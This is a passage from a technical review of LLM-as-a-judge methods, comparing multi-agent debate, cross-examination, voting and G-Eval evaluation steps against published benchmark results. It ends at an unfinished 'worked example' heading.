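A smaller test on 300 comparisons gives another reason to doubt that the exchange mattered much. The best network, with two layers and no limit on the number of reviewers, scored 65.7%. A single reviewer that reread and revised its own review over three layers scored 65.3%, one comparison fewer. Adding a third layer to the best network lowered its score to 65.0%.

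Most of the benefit remained without separate roles, unlike in ChatEval. Removing the roles from the best network lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, or five comparisons.

The design did better with GPT-4 on Chinese answers, scoring 74%, compared with 67% for GPT-4 alone and 68% for Wang and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues do not give separate results for the two layers in this test, so the gain could again have come mainly from the different angles.

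### Peer discussion

In Li, Patel and Du's discussion method, two models first review a pair of answers separately. Each checks for unsupported information, then whether the answer covers the core of the question, then coherence. The models then take turns reading both reviews and any earlier replies, and each keeps or changes its preference. In most cases, the two models agreed by the fourth turn.

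The main test used 140 questions with two long answers each, written by people or by GPT-3, and expert preferences between them. Accuracy depended on which reviewer spoke first:

| Reviewers | First alone | Second alone | First speaks first | Second speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | 72.9% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 72.9% | 57.9% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude, temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 | 66.4% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 67.1% |
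| GPT-4, temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 | 72.9% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 75.7% |

Discussion mostly brought the weaker reviewer up to the level of the stronger one. Claude got up to ten more questions right after discussing them with GPT-4, while GPT-4 gained at most two. Two copies of GPT-4 reached the highest accuracy, so discussion didn't need different models to work. But two copies of Claude did worse together than the better copy did alone.

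The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the discussion. When GPT-4 went first in a discussion with Claude under a generic prompt, accuracy was 71.4%, lower than for GPT-4 alone. Adding the reviewers' roles and explicit criteria to the prompt raised accuracy to 75.0%.

Li, Patel and Du found that discussion between models reduced some biases. GPT-3.5 initially preferred GPT-3's answers to human ones in 72.5% of comparisons, while people did so in 58.6%. After GPT-3.5 discussed the answers with other models, its rate fell to 62.2%. Answer order also had less influence after discussion, whereas Ma and colleagues found that verdicts became less stable. Li, Patel and Du asked both reviewers to reconsider, while Ma and colleagues encouraged one reviewer to disagree.

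But the speaking order introduced a new bias, because whichever model spoke first was less likely to change its judgment. When GPT-4 and Claude disagreed, each kept its preference if it had spoken first. GPT-4 also kept its preference more often than the other models. This helps when the stronger model is right, but it makes it harder for a weaker model to point out an error the stronger one missed.

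In a separate test, LLM reviewers compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to 80 questions. GPT-4 alone was right 35.0% of the time, and its discussions with Claude were right 36.8% of the time. An equally weighted vote of all the reviewers, without any discussion, was right 43.8% of the time.

### Cross-examination

Of these designs, *LM vs LM* is the closest to error detection, because it gives a yes/no verdict on a single claim. It calls the model that made the claim the examinee and the model that checks it the examiner. One model can play both parts with different prompts. The examination has three stages:

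1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time.
2. The examiner asks follow-up questions until it has no more or reaches the limit of five turns.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct.

In one example, the examinee's original claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner's question is who the Greek god of marriage is, and the examinee's answer is Hymenaeus. The answer also describes Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner judges the original claim to be wrong. The examiner has no outside source, so it relies on finding contradictions between the examinee's answers.

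Cohen and colleagues tested this on claims that models made when answering factual questions, using 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows averages across the datasets, with GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether it is sure | 76% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Using the probability of the answer, with a tuned cut-off | 49% | 78% | 0.59 |
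| One cross-examination | 77% | 68% | 0.72 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 81% | 75% | 0.78 |

Cross-examination found over three times as many errors as a single follow-up question, with no loss of precision. The examiner gave no clear verdict on 9% to 15% of claims. Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections, which can only raise recall.

The F1 scores need careful reading because errors were common. On PopQA, one of the datasets, 56% of GPT-3's claims were wrong, so a judge that rejected every claim would have an F1 of 0.72, the same as one cross-examination. But that judge's precision would be 56%, compared with 75.5% for the cross-examination. On LAMA, where only about 20% of the claims were wrong, rejecting every claim would give an F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.74 for one cross-examination.

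Cohen and colleagues say that removing the follow-up questions caused a large drop in performance, but they compare that version with a majority vote over three examinations. Compared with a single examination, the average loss in F1 was only 0.014. If they ran the version without follow-ups just once, most of the drop came from the lack of a majority vote.

The examiner asked six or seven questions per claim on average. Including the prompts for writing questions, asking for follow-ups and making the decision, each claim takes at least ten or so calls, or about 30 with a majority vote over three runs.

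The method fails when the examinee's false answers are consistent with each other. For example, if the examinee has learned the wrong birthplace for a writer and gives a nationality that matches it, the examiner finds no contradiction. In a sample of 96 examinations, the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim.

Each test claim was also a single short statement. To check a longer response this way, someone would first have to divide it into claims. A response with 20 claims would then take about 200 calls, or 600 with a vote of three.

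## Whether debate adds anything to a vote

A debate among three agents with two rounds of revision produces nine answers, while a vote among them uses three. If the debate scores higher, the gain may come from the discussion or from the extra answers. A fair test compares the debate with a vote over nine independent answers.

Even then, the debate uses more tokens. Suppose a question has 200 tokens and each answer has 300. An independent answer takes 200 input tokens, while a revision takes 1,100 because its prompt also contains the three earlier answers.

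### Debate against an equal number of votes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran this test on the debate method of Du and colleagues. They kept the original prompts, with three GPT-3.5 agents and two rounds of revision, but used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K instead of 100.

| Answers per problem | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
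| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote among three answers. Debate still wins that comparison here, by 0.5 to 0.7 points, but it loses to a vote among nine by 5.2 points, or about 69 problems. The second round of revision used three more answers per problem and brought no gain.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods, including ChatEval and the method of Du and colleagues. They used four models and nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, with about six calls per debate. No method significantly beat a single chain-of-thought answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and test. For GPT-4o-mini, the average accuracy on the seven tests that allow a vote was:

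| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 74.0% |
| One chain-of-thought answer | 79.0% |
| Self-consistency | 80.4% |
| ChatEval | 78.2% |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 77.7% |
| Three other debate methods | 71.3% to 76.7% |

Differences in the prompts explain part of the gap. The prompts for ChatEval and for Du and colleagues' debate did not explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning, and both methods improved when the researchers added that instruction. Debate also beat self-consistency on some tests, such as the MATH competition problems, where Du and colleagues' method scored 75.4% and self-consistency scored 74.0%.

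Zhang and colleagues argue that debate needs agents with different knowledge. They changed four of the methods so that each time an agent spoke, it used either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. With this change, Du and colleagues' debate averaged 76.7% over all nine tests, compared with 74.3% when every agent was GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when every agent was Llama.

The reported gain of 6.4% is relative to the average of the two models, but a developer would use the better one. GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same tests with a single chain of thought, slightly more than the mixed debate. The comparison also lacks a vote over both models' answers, so the gain may come from mixing the models rather than from the discussion.

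### A model in which discussion changes nothing

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation for these results. In their model, an agent's belief consists of a count for each possible answer. The agent's probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total count. A round of debate has three steps:

1. Each agent draws an answer according to its belief.
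2. Each agent reads all the answers, including its own.
3. For every answer it reads, the agent adds one to the count for that answer.

Suppose five agents each start with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of their five answers will be right, which brings the counts to 9 and 6 and leaves the probability at 0.6. It rises to 11/15, or 0.73, if all five answers are right, and falls to 6/15, or 0.40, if all five are wrong. Weighted by how likely they are, the possible outcomes average 0.6.

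The same holds for any starting belief. If an agent has belief p in the right answer and a total count of S, and it reads n answers, then np of them are right on average. Its expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Debate therefore doesn't make an agent more likely to be right, so any improvement over a single agent has to come from the vote.

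In this model, debating before the vote can slightly reduce accuracy. In the example, a majority of the five agents' initial answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, all five agents have the same belief in the correct answer, which is higher than before in some debates and lower in others. A majority of their new answers is right 67.5% of the time, because accuracy falls more when the belief drops than it improves when the belief rises.

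The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds if all agents start with the same belief and read everyone's answers, but it can fail if they start with different beliefs or read only their neighbours' answers. Choi and colleagues show that even when the agents differ, the group's expected belief can stay constant if they all read each other's answers and have equal total counts.

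A more questionable assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the model, a careful proof and a wild guess each add one to the count. Supporters of debate expect agents to find the proof more convincing. The theorem shows only that exchanging answers doesn't guarantee a gain, so it leaves open whether real models recognise the better argument.

### How well the model fits

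Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, and a vote over the agents' initial answers was more accurate on average than the best debate format. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the debate 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote used only five answers per question, a third of what a two-round debate uses.

Qwen's result depends on two mathematics tests, where the vote was far ahead. On the other five tests, the same debate format averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. For Llama, the vote still led on those five.

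The theorem predicts that the average accuracy of individual agents stays flat during debate. It mostly did after the first round, but not in the first round itself. In that round, reading other agents' answers lowered the accuracy of Qwen agents from 81.4% to 54.0% on arithmetic questions and from 87.1% to 77.4% on GSM8K. The first round changed accuracy little on the remaining tests.

The comparison also depends on how a program extracts the final answers. With Du and colleagues' extraction program, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and the vote 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues then told the agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older program had apparently missed many correct answers, so some of the early evidence for debate may reflect tidier formatting of debate's answers.

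Only one of the seven tests, HH-RLHF, resembles judging, because the agents choose the more helpful and less harmful of two texts. Votes scored 48.7% with Qwen and 49.7% with Llama, while the best debates scored 50.7% and 54.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so these models were too weak at the task to show which method is better. Three GPT-4 agents did a little better, scoring 56.1% with a vote and 54.6% to 55.8% with debate.

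Choi and colleagues also tried to improve debate by letting agents keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority. This made the debate behave more like a vote, which raised Qwen's two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, close to the plain vote's 76.9%. A version that kept every correct answer unchanged reached 82.9% after five rounds, but it only works if the correct answers are already known.

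### Changing right answers to wrong ones

Discussion raises an agent's accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. This becomes harder as the agent improves. If an agent is right on 80 of 100 items, correcting 30% of its errors gains six items, but overturning 10% of its right answers loses eight. At this accuracy, discussion helps only if the percentage of right answers it spoils is less than a quarter of the percentage of wrong answers it corrects.

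Zhang and colleagues compared each debate method with a single direct answer, counting the wrong answers that debate corrected and the right ones it overturned. ChatEval and two other methods did a lot of both. Du and colleagues' method overturned fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones.

Models have this difficulty even without pressure from others. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its own answers twice. Its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On GSM8K it kept about three quarters of its initial answers, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

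When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to protect right answers from revision, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%. GPT-3.5 could often produce a better answer on a second attempt but couldn't identify which answers needed revising. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3 points after two reviews, depending on the wording of the request, so the large drop on that benchmark is not typical of stronger models.

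Seeing other agents' answers pulls an agent toward agreeing with them. In one debate that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the question is what a person feels when having fun. Two agents chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, the first two switched to "laughter" and the third switched to "pleasure". This reversed the majority, although no agent had offered new evidence.

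More often, the agents converge. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model debate the answer pairs in JudgeBench. The initial verdicts were mixed, but by the second round the seven judges tended to be either all correct or all wrong. At that point they effectively cast a single vote, so taking the majority can't correct an error.

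### Debating judges and voting judges

Laddha and colleagues, whose debates on yes/no verdicts all lowered accuracy, also tested voting. They formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference of about 39 verdicts out of 64,824. Voting added almost nothing, and the losses from debate were larger:

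| Debaters | Debate | Strongest member alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% | −0.69 |
| Copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% | −0.77 |
| Different models, best result | 84.52% | 87.81% | −3.29 |

The debates and the panels used different sets of models, so these results don't directly compare debate with an equal vote. Phi-4-mini alone did even better, at 88.22%, when it gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes/no verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that was right.

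Ma and colleagues' tests of bias, in which a critic challenged the judge, help to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several opinions. The table shows how often the final verdict on MT-Bench stayed the same after each change to the prompt, averaged over nine pairs of judge and critic:

| Change to the prompt | No debate | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 79.1% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
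| One answer lengthened | 72.9% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 74.6% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Instruction to reason about the task first | 81.9% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

Nearly all the damage came in the first round, and later rounds reversed little of it. Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge, a model that reads separate judgments from two to four models and then decides. Reading other opinions did little harm in this setup, where the judges did not have to answer a critic. The meta-judge's stability was typically within about two percentage points of a single judge's. With GPT-4o-mini as the meta-judge and four judgments to read, 81.9% of verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, compared with 79.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

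*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares panels and debates on SAGE, a collection of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are close in quality. The table shows the share of pairs on which the two orders led to conflicting verdicts. For panels, the "judge alone" figure is for the panel's best member.

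| Method | Easy, alone | Easy, combined | Hard, alone | Hard, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three strong models | 7.2% | 6.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| Panel of three weaker models | 13.3% | 11.6% | 41.5% | 40.0% |
| ChatEval with Qwen3-4B | 12.9% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| ChatEval with Qwen3-30B | 18.0% | 26.1% | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Panels made verdicts slightly more consistent, while debate made them much less consistent in three of four cases. The exception, Qwen3-30B on the hard version, is doubtful because Feng and colleagues give its conflict rate as 64.9% in one place and 41.3% in another. Compared with the lower figure, debate made this judge worse too. Changing the roles, cutting the debate to one round or having the agents speak simultaneously did not bring ChatEval back to the level of a single judge.

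Among 13 single judges, those that gave more conflicting verdicts also tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A consistent judge can still be wrong, however, and Feng and colleagues did not show that this relationship holds for debates.

### Where debate did better

The debates that Hu and colleagues ran give more support to the method. Seven copies of a model judged each item, then read the whole discussion and revised their verdicts for up to ten rounds, unless they all agreed earlier. The comparison was a vote over the seven initial verdicts. These are the results for the strongest model and for one of the smaller ones:

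| Test | Gemini 2.0 Flash, vote | Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate | Llama 3.1 8B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.8% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 74.3% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| BIG-Bench | 81.5% | 82.3% | 81.8% | 74.0% |

Across all models and tests, including two with images, debate won 15 of 22 comparisons, lost six and tied one. The average gain was only 0.3 points because the losses on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, were large. On LLMBar, which includes pairs where the worse answer is superficially more appealing, all four models gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points.

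The vote used seven verdicts per item, while a full debate could use 77. But a larger vote would probably not have matched Gemini's debate on LLMBar. Seven verdicts improved on a single one by only 1.1 points, which suggests that the judge was mostly repeating the same errors. Some of the 4.1 points that debate added may therefore come from the discussion itself, although the reported standard errors are above two points for both methods.

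Hu and colleagues also saved computation by stopping debates early. After each round, their program models how the number of correct judges varies across items, and it stops the debate once this distribution has barely changed for two rounds in a row. Debates ended after two to eight rounds, and accuracy fell by at most about one point. As described, the rule counts correct verdicts, so a developer would need labelled items to use it.

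They also prove that, under certain conditions, debate is more accurate than a vote over the initial answers, which seems to contradict the theorem by Choi and colleagues. In their model, each agent responds according to its interpretation of the task, and one interpretation is correct. The theorem requires at least one initial response to fit the correct interpretation better than it fits any other. The other agents treat that response as evidence, move toward the correct interpretation and become more likely to answer correctly.

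The two theorems differ in their assumptions about persuasion. Choi and colleagues give right and wrong answers equal weight, while Hu and colleagues assume that a good response points its readers toward the truth. Hu and colleagues also assume that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, which they acknowledge may fail if agents copy each other or share strong biases. Llama's loss of 7.8 points on BIG-Bench shows that real debates don't always meet these conditions.

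Whether good arguments win may depend on what the prompt tells the agents to do. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on error detection, using the ReaLMistake benchmark and six pairs of different models. Picking the correct answer every time the models in a pair disagreed would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, so debate had plenty of room to improve on that model.

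Chen and colleagues compared three sets of debate instructions. In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned verdict before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the models try to agree. In collaborative debate, each model adds evidence the other missed, accepts the other's correct points and looks for weaknesses in its own claims before a judge decides.

They scored the results with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight:

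F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model alone on four of the six pairs. Its debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Consensus-seeking debate could help when the two models were about equally good, but when one was stronger, it tended to give up correct verdicts to reach agreement. Only collaborative debate beat the stronger model on average. Chen and colleagues report that it also beat self-consistency with the same token budget, a comparison most earlier debate methods failed.

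F2 penalizes false alarms only lightly. If half of the responses contain errors, a judge that flags every response has an F2 of 0.83. A protocol that encourages models to bring up missed problems could therefore raise recall and F2 while also flagging more error-free responses.

Chen and colleagues support their design with game theory. Debaters whose only goal is to win may send uninformative messages, and debaters whose only goal is to agree leave out useful objections. Their proof that collaborative debate does better assumes that the debaters aim to inform the judge, which a prompt can request but not guarantee. The method enforces part of this by using a program to check that each quotation matches the source text exactly. Some of the gain may come from this check, which a single judge could also use.

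## Giving the judge written evaluation steps

Developers can also try to improve a single judge by telling it how to examine a text. The best-known method is *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which has a model write its own evaluation steps for each quality being measured, then includes those steps in the judge's prompt.

### How G-Eval works

The coherence test for news summaries shows the procedure:

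1. A person writes a task description, which tells the judge to rate one summary of a news article on one quality.
2. A person also defines the criterion. A coherent summary is well organised, and its sentences build on each other instead of forming a pile of related facts. The scale runs from 1 to 5.
3. The developer adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5.
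4. The developer adds the article, the summary and a form with a blank next to "Coherence". The judge fills in a number and nothing else.
5. A program calculates the expected score from the probabilities of the possible numbers.

With GPT-4, Liu and colleagues estimated the expected score from 20 samples, so these results combine evaluation steps with repeated sampling.

They call the steps an automatic chain of thought, but the steps are general instructions that stay the same for every summary, and the judge writes no reasoning about the text it is scoring. In the prompt for rating how engaging a reply is, the last step calls for a brief explanation, but the form does not allow one.

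### How steps could help or fail

Written steps could help by setting the order in which the judge works. A judge that looks for the article's key points before reading the summary may more easily notice that one is missing. The steps could also remind the judge to cover everything that matters, and they could fix the meaning of vague words such as "coherence".

But the coherence steps amount to reading both texts, comparing them and giving a score, which a capable model would probably do anyway. They also depart from the definition of coherence by including coverage of the key points, which has more to do with relevance.

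Evaluation steps can also omit an important check. In Liu and colleagues' example, the article describes a row between the football pundit Paul Merson and the Tottenham player Andros Townsend, a late substitute. The summary wrongly describes Merson as the substitute, but the coherence steps don't include checking who did what. G-Eval has a separate criterion for factual consistency, but a developer who wrote similar steps for error detection could easily leave out a whole type of error.

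### What the steps added

In 2023, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.514 on SummEval and 0.588 on Topical-Chat. The best earlier method, a smaller trained model called UniEval, had reached 0.474 and 0.417.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method and repeated the SummEval test:

| Criterion | Full G-Eval | Without steps | Bare scoring prompt |
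|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.513 |
| Consistency | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.421 |
| Fluency | 0.506 | 0.483 | 0.447 |
| Relevance | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.479 |

The steps added between 0.009 and 0.023, or 0.016 on average. The much lower figures in the last column come from a row labelled "Description", for which GPT-4 received only a request to score each quality from 1 to 5, with no task introduction, definitions or steps. Removing all three lowered the figures by about 0.07 on average, and the steps explain less than a quarter of that drop.

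Using the expected score instead of a single score also added 0.016 on average, so the steps helped GPT-4 about as much as averaging did.

The reported average of 0.514 does not match the table, whose first column averages 0.536. The preprint gave lower fluency correlations, 0.455 with steps and 0.403 without. The published version changed these figures but kept the old averages. The preprint's four figures for full G-Eval average 0.523, so 0.514 does not match them either.

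The fluency comparison is doubtful for another reason. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, recalculated the preprint's correlations from the code and GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues released, and got different numbers. They also found that the released fluency results came from a prompt without steps. The released prompt asked for a score from 1 to 3, although the human raters used a scale from 1 to 5.

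Liu and colleagues ran one test that resembles error detection. On QAGS, which measures whether summaries contain claims their source does not support, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average correlation of 0.611, against 0.575 for UniEval. But the prompt they print for this task defines factual consistency and asks whether the summary contains an inconsistency. It includes no evaluation steps, so the result does not show that steps help a judge find errors.

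### Direct tests of the steps

Chiang and Lee tested the steps on ChatGPT, again averaging 20 scores per text. They also tried a prompt without steps that asked the judge to analyse the text before scoring it. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval:

| Criterion | Steps, score only | No steps, score only | No steps, analysis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.450 | 0.344 | 0.635 |
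| Consistency | 0.370 | 0.328 | 0.537 |
| Fluency | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.479 |
| Relevance | 0.403 | 0.353 | 0.444 |

The steps significantly improved results on three criteria and significantly worsened them on fluency. On Topical-Chat they made little difference to three of the four qualities, but the correlation for groundedness fell from 0.358 to 0.311. When Chiang and Lee instead computed the correlation within each conversation and then averaged, it rose slightly. They say the generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

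On every SummEval criterion, having the judge write about the particular text helped more than giving it evaluation steps. Part of this gain came from the form of the request. When ChatGPT gave its score before explaining it, the correlations were also higher than with G-Eval, although the explanation could not have influenced the score. Asking a question such as how coherent the summary was, without demanding "score only", raised the correlation on three of the four criteria, even though ChatGPT still mostly answered with a single number.

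G-Eval also depended on varied samples. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 reduced its correlation for coherence from 0.450 to 0.356, while the analysis-first prompt's correlation fell only from 0.635 to 0.589.

With a stronger judge and more detailed criteria, the steps had no measurable effect. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, a different team, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), added G-Eval-style steps to a GPT-4 prompt that already contained detailed scoring criteria. The average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.523 both with and without the steps. They suggest that judging text quality, unlike mathematics, doesn't require a strict chain of reasoning, so the steps only clarify what the judge should look for, which detailed criteria already do.

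### Attempts to reproduce G-Eval

Wu, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *SEEval*, ran G-Eval on Claude 3 Sonnet and compared it with Chiang and Lee's analysis-first prompt. They also tried a method of their own, in which the model first explains what the task means, what is new about it and how it relates to what it already knows. This explanation then becomes part of the prompt for every text. The average Spearman correlations were:

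| Test | G-Eval | Analysis first | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, one run | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.524 |
| SummEval, 20 samples | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Topical-Chat, one run | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
| Topical-Chat, 20 samples | 0.556 | 0.649 | 0.652 |

When rerun, G-Eval came fairly close to its original results. Averaging 20 samples took over 20 times as long as a single run and did not improve the results. For factual consistency on SummEval, the correlation was 0.571 with one run at temperature 0 and 0.470 with 20 samples at temperature 1.

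Self-explanation also beat G-Eval on both datasets with three other models, by 0.008 to 0.044. A longer explanation of the task can therefore be more useful than G-Eval's short steps. However, Wu and colleagues kept those steps in the prompt, so their results do not show how much the steps contribute.

Open models gave less even results. Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, ran G-Eval on SummEval with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B:

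| Criterion | Original, GPT-4 | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Consistency | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 0.51 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Relevance | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Herserant and Guigue seem to have compared G-Eval with UniEval's published figures by mistake, so the differences they report are misleading. Against the right figures, Gemma reproduced the results on three of the four criteria reasonably well. Its collapse on fluency may come from the wrong scale in the released prompt, if they used that prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet had no such problem, with a fluency correlation of about 0.47.

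Success on one task is also a poor guide to success on another. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested LLM judges on software engineering tasks. G-Eval's scores agreed well with people's on code translated between programming languages, but so did those of GPT-4o with a plain prompt. On written descriptions of code, the LLM judges' correlations with human scores rarely reached 0.30, and older automatic measures did better.

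### When detailed instructions help

If steps mainly clarify the criterion, their value should depend on how well the judge's training already covers it. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges increasingly detailed prompts on eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo's average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt referred only to quality and 0.468 when it included the criterion's name. Adding a definition and a description of each score raised the correlation only to 0.469. The same additions raised the correlation for the small model Llama 3 8B from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered it for Phi-3 Medium from 0.367 to 0.334.

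The benefit also varied by task. Averaged over the judges, the full instructions added only 0.007 on SummEval but 0.043 on ROSCOE, where people had marked problems such as missing steps in solutions to reasoning tasks.

Criteria written for particular tasks can matter much more. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used BIGGEN-Bench, whose hand-written criteria describe in detail what a good answer to a task looks like. Removing these criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.641 to 0.555. Most models can judge fluency without a definition, but they need a description of what an unusual task requires.

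More detail did not always help, though. Describing only the highest and lowest scores worked at least as well as describing all five. When the prompt included the criteria and a reference answer, reasoning before scoring made almost no difference to GPT-4o's correlation (0.666 against 0.664). When the prompt included neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487.

Detailed instructions can also make a judge more stable without making it more accurate. On Topical-Chat, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions reduced how much scores varied with the wording of the prompt, the problem that Subasic and colleagues measured. It also found that chain-of-thought prompting reduced this variation further.

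For yes/no verdicts, detailed instructions may mainly change which mistakes a judge makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested judges that checked answers against a reference. Their longest prompt contained classification rules, a step-by-step procedure and extra examples. Detailed prompts barely changed accuracy, but the share of mistakes in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. The judges therefore accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. Because the prompt changed several things at once, the effect of the steps alone is unknown.

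### Instructions written by models and by people

G-Eval lets the model write its steps because writing them by hand for every task takes time. The closest comparisons between model and human writing use rubrics, which are lists of requirements for a good response. *RubricBench* (2026) gave judges either their own rubrics or ones written by people. Judges did persistently worse with their own, and more computation did not close the gap, so part of the difficulty is deciding what to check.

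A common way to generate a rubric is to show the judge only the user's request. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline in which the judge works out what a strong answer needs, lists the most likely failures and turns them into four to seven requirements. Because the judge hasn't seen the response, it can't add a check for an unexpected mistake. G-Eval's steps have the same limitation, since the model writes them from the task description and criterion alone.

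Human-written examples can help a model write rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared the scores judges gave using generated rubrics with those they gave using human-written ones, and found Spearman correlations between 0.331 and 0.545. The correlation was highest when the model was shown human rubrics for similar questions before it wrote a new one.

Liu, Yang and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 texts with expert ratings and had it write down the criteria the experts seemed to be using. A program kept the criteria that best reproduced the ratings, and GPT-4 revised them using examples on which it still disagreed with the experts. The revised criteria raised the average Spearman correlation over a prompt without criteria from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval and from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom, another set of news summaries. However, the method requires labelled data, which G-Eval was meant to do without.

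### A preference for LLM-written summaries

Evaluation steps did not remove G-Eval's bias towards text written by language models. Liu and colleagues grouped pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, by whether people preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated them equally good. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score in all three groups, even where people preferred the human summaries.

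The differences were small, with all the averages between about 3.75 and 4. People also barely agreed on these comparisons (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so the human preferences are uncertain. Repeating the test without steps might have shown whether the steps made the bias stronger or weaker, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that a model may use the same criteria to write a summary as to judge one. Any evaluation steps it writes would then reflect those criteria too. They warn that using such scores to train new models could reinforce the judge's preferences instead of improving the writing.

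## Checklists of yes-or-no questions

G-Eval's judge reads its evaluation steps and writes a single score, so nobody can tell whether it followed them. A checklist turns such instructions into yes/no questions. The judge records an answer to each, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a verdict. A developer can then see which requirement a response failed and check the judge's answer.

### A worked example

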